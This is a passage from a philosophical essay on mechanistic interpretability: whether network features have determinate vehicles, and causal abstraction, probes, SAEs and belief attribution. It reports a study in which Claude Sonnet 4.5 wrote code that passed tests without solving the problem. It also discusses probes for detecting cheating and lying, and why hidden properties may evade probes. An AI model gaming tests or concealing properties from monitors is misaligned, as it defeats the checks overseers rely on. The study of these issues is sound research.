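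The usual reply is that implementing a computation takes more than the right sequence of states. The causal requirement is that being in state A must make the system go into state B. The counterfactual requirement is that the system would still have followed the machine's rules if it had started in a different state or received a different input. The labels on the rock describe only what happened in those four seconds, so they don't meet the counterfactual requirement.

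*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) explains why the theorem of Sutter and colleagues makes this reply look too weak. Philosophers had presumed that causal and counterfactual requirements would block the argument. Interchange interventions test both requirements, since they change a cause and check what would have happened. But if any map between network and algorithm is allowed, every network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task.

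Something must therefore limit how we group physical states. The voltages in Shagrir's device could be grouped in only a few ways, and what the device was connected to could decide between them. But an alignment map can group activation vectors in endless ways. Drayson's criterion excludes many of these groupings. If only a deep reversible network can extract what the states in a group have in common, and nothing in the model's later layers does so, the grouping comes from the map rather than the model.

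This doesn't justify allowing only linear maps. The next layer starts from weighted sums, but several layers together can compute complicated functions, so a network may be sensitive to a property that no single direction captures.

### Narrowing the choice

Sutter and colleagues call their problem a dilemma because both options have a drawback. Linear maps may miss contents that a network encodes nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps find any content in any network. Their own results give some support to linear maps. The Pythia model with 410 million weights started succeeding at the names task after about 3,000 training steps, and the linear map's score rose along with the model's performance. The most complex nonlinear map scored almost perfectly from the start of training. But the researchers say they can't turn this into a formal argument, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than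 the model itself.

Testing on unfamiliar material limits which maps are acceptable without assuming any particular code. It exposes maps that work only for familiar names. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues found still changed 74.8% of the model's answers on sentences with new names, places and objects. But the direction they tested in the MLP layer, which had a smaller effect, also kept that effect on new sentences. So this kind of test can rule out a map that has memorised its examples, but not a dormant pathway.

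Méloux and colleagues suggest returning to a stricter form of causal abstraction, in which researchers must account for all of a network's states and give a causal reason for leaving any out. In the adding network, we could leave out W because swapping it changes nothing. If two units can each serve as A OR B, an explanation that includes only one is incomplete, and a complete explanation might describe them as two copies of one value instead of two rival vehicles. The triviality theorem covers only swaps of values that real inputs can produce, so it might not apply to a stricter standard. Researchers could also test arbitrary values, but only a tiny fraction of them in a large network.

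Another approach is to choose between explanations using several independent criteria, including accuracy, success with new data and simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose this in *Evaluating Explanations*, citing a case in which two teams gave seemingly valid but mutually inconsistent explanations of the same model. They also value explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small edit improves the balance between accuracy and complexity.

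These criteria count heavily against a map that works like a look-up table, since it is complex and fails on new names. They are less decisive against the suspect direction in the MLP layer, which is as simple as the one in the residual stream. A better reason to doubt that direction is that swapping the whole layer has almost no effect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't narrow the explanations of their networks to one, and they ask whether one extra unit is a reason to reject an explanation.

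Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid choosing an explanation. They test whether two models use the same algorithm without saying what it is:

1. They make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the algorithm.
2. They measure how well a linear transformation can turn one model's activations into those of its own variant, and into those of the other model.
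3. They repeat this many times. If a model is no closer to its own variants than to the other model, the two probably use the same algorithm. The score, congruity, runs from 0 to 1.

They tried the method on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for the task, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between models with the same program. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and only 0.01 between sorting and counting models. All the models were at least 96% accurate, so their answers alone would hardly have distinguished them.

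The models came from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia. On the names task, congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. Sun and Toneva hope that researchers will be able to study a small model and then apply the explanation to a larger one.

This is good evidence that activations can distinguish algorithms even when nobody can state them. But researchers need to have found a circuit before they can use the method, because they have to know which parts they can safely change. The method also relies on linear comparisons. And because it compares whole sets of activations, two models can get a high score even if nobody knows which direction, unit or group of heads carries the order of the names in either model.

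## Which claims about a network depend on a determinate vehicle

Sun and Toneva can compare models without identifying any vehicle, but other claims about networks depend on one. Vehicle indeterminacy threatens those claims if Mace's argument about brains also applies to networks.

### From brains to networks

Mace wrote about neuroscience, but her argument is easy to restate for features, in the sense of structures inside a network:

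1. Researchers have reason to call a structure the network's own vehicle for some content only if they can find it again by other means and rule out rival candidates.
2. To find it again they need a standard of similarity, and the usual standards, such as a cosine similarity of 0.7, are conventions.
3. To rule out rivals, they have to change one candidate while holding the others fixed.
4. They can't do this well enough to leave only one candidate.
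5. So they lack good reason to say that the features they report are the network's own vehicles.

In a brain, step 4 rests largely on the imprecision of the tools, but little of this applies to a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and intervene at any point as precisely as they like. They can set one unit to 3.7 without changing the rest of its layer, whereas someone who shines light on a mouse's tagged cells can't choose how each cell fires.

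Step 2 is also weaker for a single network. Its weights stay fixed after training, so nothing drifts, and researchers can return to a direction by its coordinates, much as they can to a cell by its location. When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained with a new seed fails to find a direction, that direction is still there, though it may never have been a vehicle. Conventions about similarity matter more when researchers compare different models.

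But precision doesn't eliminate rival candidates. Méloux and colleagues knew every weight in their XOR network and still found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. An exact intervention can also push a network into a state it never enters on its own, as the dormant unit example showed. Step 4 therefore still holds, but for a different reason than in brains. The tools for studying a brain can't separate the candidates, whereas in a small network researchers can test each candidate separately and several pass.

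This affects what kind of indeterminacy it is. Mace considers it epistemic in brains. But the XOR network has only six hidden units and four possible inputs, and there is no further physical fact about it to discover. If two candidate vehicles still fit equally well, either we need a sharper definition of a vehicle or there is no fact about which one it is. In a large language model, there is again something we don't know, because we can know every weight without knowing what the weights do together. Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, makes this point in its post *how emotions affect llms*: all the components are open to inspection, but the principles of their collective function are unclear.

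The argument also assumes that networks have representations in the sense that brains do. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, discusses whether theories developed for animals apply to networks unchanged, with adjustments, or not at all. It gives two reasons to doubt that they apply unchanged. Language models learn from text, so they are connected to the world through the people who wrote it. It is also unclear whether training is the kind of selection that can give an internal state a function.

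The worry about text is mainly about content, since a state that represented only what people write about bridges would still need a vehicle. The worry about selection is more basic, because a network whose states had no functions might have no representations at all. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites a reply by Mollo and Millière, who argue that training does select internal states for their effects.

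### Harding's three conditions

Supposing that networks do have representations, researchers need a test for which activity counts as one. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for language models in 2023. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paraphrase, a pattern of activity represents a property if it meets all of them:

1. Information: the pattern correlates with the property closely enough for researchers to train a probe that reads the property from it.
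2. Use: if researchers remove this information from the pattern, the model does worse at tasks that depend on the property.
3. Misrepresentation: researchers can transfer the information from one input's pattern to another's, and this makes the model more likely to mistake the second input for one that has the property.

In the network that added a, b and c, units U and W both held a + b, but the output unit did not use W. U therefore meets all three conditions, while W meets only the condition on information.

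The conditions don't guarantee a single vehicle, however. Suppose we replace U and W with two copies of U, each connected to the output with a weight of 0.5. With inputs of 1, 2 and 3, both copies hold 3 and the output is 1.5 + 1.5 + 3 = 6. If we set one copy to 9, the value of a + b in the other run, the output is 4.5 + 1.5 + 3 = 9. If we set both copies to 9, the output is 12. Both the individual copies and the pair carry the information, contribute to the output and can make it wrong.

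Drayson's criterion favours the pair of copies, because the output unit responds only to their sum. A realist could therefore combine her criterion with Harding's conditions. That would work well here, but in a language model researchers would have to find out what every later layer responds to.

### One finding at five strengths

Claims about a network differ in how much they depend on a determinate vehicle, as a finding about emotions shows. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotion concepts. Starting from words for emotions, they found directions in the model's state space that they call emotion vectors.

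In one experiment, Claude kept failing a programming task and eventually wrote code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Activity along the vector for desperation rose in the steps before it took this shortcut. When the researchers amplified the activity, Claude took the shortcut about 70% of the time. When they suppressed it, the shortcuts almost disappeared. (A representation of desperation isn't a feeling of desperation, and nothing below depends on whether Claude has feelings.)

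| Kind of claim | The finding stated at that strength | Does it need a determinate vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | Activity along the desperation vector rises before Claude takes the shortcut | No |
| Changing a direction has a predictable effect | Amplifying the vector makes Claude take the shortcut more often | No |
| The network uses the information | In ordinary runs, this activity helps to cause the shortcut | It needs a real cause, but not a unique one |
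| This direction is the representation | The desperation vector is Claude's representation of desperation | Yes |
| The list is complete | The emotion vectors include every emotion concept that affects what Claude does | Yes, for every item on the list and for nothing outside it |

A correlation is enough to show that information is present, even if a hundred other directions correlate just as well. But this claim is weak. If different inputs always produce different activation vectors, as Sutter and colleagues assumed, a layer contains information about every property of the input text, and a powerful enough probe could in principle read any of them. The claim is informative only when researchers say how simple a probe can be and still succeed. Barez and colleagues note that earlier researchers produced a rich catalogue of the information in networks' activations, and they urge care about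 what follows from such findings.

The same caution applies to comparisons between models. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, large models trained in different ways come to represent things alike because they all approximate the same reality. Like Laakso and Cottrell, researchers check whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that this doesn't show what the models represent. They cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that chance correlations increase as models grow. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared. Landau and Keren think that to show what the models represent, researchers would have to identify the vehicles, show what they do inside the model, and explain how they contribute to its successes and failures.

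Predictably controlling a model's behavior doesn't require a determinate vehicle either. Someone who wants Claude to cheat less can suppress the desperation vector and count how often Claude cheats on new tasks. If cheating reliably falls, the method works, even if the vector mixes desperation with urgency or repeated failure.

Successful steering does not by itself establish that a network normally uses the steered direction. When researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz infer normal use from this result, which they take to show that the feature is a causal lever that the model exploits. But the model never reaches that level by itself, so the experiment is better evidence about control than about ordinary use.

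For desperation, the suppression experiment is more relevant because it tests whether Claude still cheats without the activity. It would be most convincing if the researchers removed only the rise that occurs before the shortcut. Pushing the activity far below its usual level might prevent cheating for some other reason, such as making Claude unusually calm. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), makes a similar distinction, reporting separately that representations of positive emotions correlate with Claude's preferences and that steering them changes those preferences.

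Even good evidence that the network uses this vector doesn't show that it is *the* representation of desperation. *when emotion descriptors fail* contrasts the vectors with research by Wang and colleagues, who looked for emotion circuits made of attention heads and neurons. The two accounts may be compatible, since heads and neurons could produce the vectors, but that would leave open whether the vehicle is the vector, the parts that produce it, or both.

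The desperation vector's content is also uncertain. Beckmann and Queloz describe two checks that Templeton and colleagues made on the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The feature was sensitive, because it responded to the bridge in different languages and in pictures. It was also specific, because its strongest activations were all for the bridge. To pass the second check, the desperation vector would have to respond less strongly to panic, urgency and mere failure than to desperation. Starting from the word "desperate" doesn't settle whether it does. Researchers who start this way find a vehicle by assuming a content, as Mace and Roskies describe.

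A more cautious claim avoids some of these problems. Williams and colleagues separate the question of which contents a model has learned to represent from that of what carries them. Researchers could have good evidence that Claude somehow represents desperation, and that this affects its behaviour, while leaving open what the vehicle is. They would be claiming, as an entity realist might, that a vehicle exists, but not that they had found it.

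### Is there a true list of features?

A list of features can be complete only if there is a definite set of features to list. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called the hope that such a set exists the "strong feature hypothesis". It combines the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which every feature is a direction, with the claim that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. Together, these ideas imply that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole computation.

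Smith doubted many researchers would defend this outright, but thought some of their plans assumed it. One such plan is to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe. Researchers at Anthropic had trained an SAE with 34 million entries and speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features to find.

He objects that we don't know what counts as a single concept. *Dog* could be one concept or a combination of breeds, and *greyhound* could be a concept of its own. A bigger dictionary doesn't help, because a large enough SAE could learn a separate entry for every piece of data. He also objects that some variables may have no counterpart in the text. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and researchers who looked only at which inputs activated the counter would struggle to interpret it.

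Smith's most important objection comes from Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. A chess program might look up a rule for how knights move. Or it could have many separate tendencies that together produce legal knight moves, without storing the rule anywhere. Dennett called the second case tacit representation. Smith also gives the example of AlphaZero, which plays chess partly by searching possible continuations. If it chooses a move because of a search 200 moves deep, the reason may not be written down in any one place.

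Smith later wrote that he should have called the hypothesis wrong. He now thinks an infinite regress was probably always fatal to it. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature, something must explain how the feature understands the concept. The regress seems less damaging than he suggests, because a feature can be a vehicle without understanding anything, provided that the rest of the network uses it in the right way. But the regress does show that a catalogue of features can't replace an account of how the network uses them. The objection about tacit knowledge is harder to answer because, if it is right, a network can have a property that no catalogue could contain.

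Anyone who accepts these objections can still believe in coarser determinate vehicles, such as subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable SAE directions stayed in much the same subspace when the seed changed. On this view, *desperation*, *panic* and *fear* might be positions in one subspace for distress, and the choice of a direction for each would be arbitrary, like the choice of axes for a map. This would explain why some directions don't recur, but it explains less when the subspace is very large, as it was in GPT-2.

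Paulo and Belrose call SAE features a useful decomposition, which avoids the question of whether it is the true one. Williams and colleagues add that researchers often worry when one feature splits into several in a larger dictionary, but that splitting is a problem only if a single decomposition is correct. In biology, mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuron fires because ion channels open and close, and neither description is the only true one. The comparison works well for features that split, but a realist can accept it, because ion channels and neurons are equally real. It helps less with two dictionaries of the same size that divide the same activity in incompatible ways.

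Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. They argue that a network that has learned to generalise contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the form of computations over learned representations, and that researchers can extract it. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values for each layer match the network's activations, which is more demanding than getting the outputs right. They also hold that each network has only one underlying explanation.

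Their standard would reject many of the circuits in the XOR network, because a circuit that leaves out a unit gives no value for it. But it wouldn't reject either reading of the unit that could be an OR gate or a copy. Both readings are perfectly faithful, because they give the unit the same value for every real input.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow that the best explanation for people depends on what they want to do with it and on the concepts they already have. In their example, researchers who use an SAE assume that features are directions and that few are active at once. Those who choose a top-k SAE also assume that a feature is rarely both weak and important. A network could therefore contain one explanation while researchers with different assumptions extract different simplified versions of it.

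### Beliefs without vehicles

Features such as *desperation* or *Golden Gate Bridge* are concepts, but people who worry about an AI system usually want to know what it believes and wants. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that finding the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a model doesn't show whether it represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we knew the complete proposition, the model could believe it, want it to be true or merely suppose it. Similarly, activity along the desperation vector doesn't show that Claude represents *itself* as desperate, because, according to Anthropic, emotion vectors also respond to characters who display the emotion.

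Propositional interpretability is Chalmers's term for the study of a system's beliefs, goals and similar states. Its main challenge is to build a thought logger, a program that lists these states as they occur. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, then an 80% confidence that a queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. Such a log doesn't mention vehicles, and Chalmers treats a record of the mechanism behind each entry as optional.

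He distinguishes judgements a system is making now, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing beliefs, which it would encode in its weights. Standing beliefs can't all have their own vehicles. Someone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that either Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and such combinations are endless.

Some philosophers don't think a belief needs a vehicle. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something is roughly being disposed to act, react and reason as believers typically do. On this view, a model could believe that knights move in an L shape even if its knowledge were entirely tacit. Researchers could still use its activations as evidence of how it would behave in situations they hadn't tested.

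An experiment that Chalmers discusses shows how the two approaches differ. Meng and colleagues found that activations in a middle layer of a language model were especially important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then edited the layer so that the model completed the sentence with "Rome" instead. The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't produce "the Eiffel Tower" when given "Rome has a tower called".

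If the belief has a vehicle in that layer, the researchers apparently changed only part of it, or changed something that only helps to retrieve it. A dispositional view doesn't require deciding which they changed. On that view, the edited model partly believes that the tower is in Rome, because it has some of a believer's dispositions and lacks others.

The dispositional view has more trouble accounting for the reasons behind an action. Listing Inspector Clouseau's dispositions might not reveal whether he used his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train. Chalmers suggests that an ideal log would link each state to the earlier states that produced it, and those links would require separate causes inside the system. So saying that a model acted on one belief rather than another probably requires a vehicle, though attributing a belief to the model may not.

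Current methods are a long way from either kind of log. In one of Chalmers's examples, researchers trained probes to read the board from the activity of a network that plays Othello. When they changed that activity so that a probe read a white tile instead of a black one, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. This is good evidence that the network represents the board, but the researchers had to choose in advance to look for tiles. Feng and colleagues went further with probes that combine names and countries into propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy, but again only for categories they had chosen in advance. A thought logger would also have to find beliefs that nobody was looking for.

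### Detecting a property and ruling one out

Smith distinguishes existence proofs, which show that a model has some property, from exhaustive guarantees, which show that it lacks one. Vehicle indeterminacy matters much more for the guarantees.

Suppose researchers train a probe to detect a known kind of cheating, using examples of a model cheating and not cheating, and then test it on examples they held back. If the probe catches 95 out of 100 new cases of cheating and raises 2 false alarms in 100 honest ones, it is useful whether it reads the vehicle, part of the vehicle or a side effect. Smith likewise doubts that a supervised probe for a particular behaviour needs a general account of how a model's states correspond to its inner workings. The probe could fail on unfamiliar tasks, especially if it reads a side effect, but researchers can test for this.

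Examples of lying are harder to label, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes something else. Researchers therefore first need a way to tell what the model believes.

Ruling out a hidden property by listing features requires much more. The property must have an explicit vehicle, the list must include it, and its label must be right in every context. But the property may be tacit, as when an animal behaves as if trying to maximise its descendants without representing that goal. The list may omit rare features, as SAEs often did on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, and a dangerous property might be active only once in a million texts. The label may be too narrow. Smith found features in small models that helped to track whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts that activated them most suggested something more specific.

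When a probe fails to find a property in a layer, the property may still be there. Suppose a layer has two units, each either 0 or 1, and the property is present when they match.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Hidden property |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Present |
| 0 | 1 | Absent |
| 1 | 0 | Absent |
| 1 | 1 | Present |

A linear probe, which applies a single threshold to a weighted sum of the two units, can get at most three of the four cases right. But the next two layers could compute the property easily, so researchers who used only linear probes could miss something that controls the model's behaviour. They can conclude only that a certain kind of probe found nothing at a certain layer on certain texts, not that the model lacks the property.

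Sometimes researchers can rule out a behaviour without identifying any vehicles. They can confirm that the XOR network never gives a wrong answer by running all four inputs, even though nobody can say which of its 85 circuits is the right one. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so a guarantee would need a proof that covers many inputs at once.
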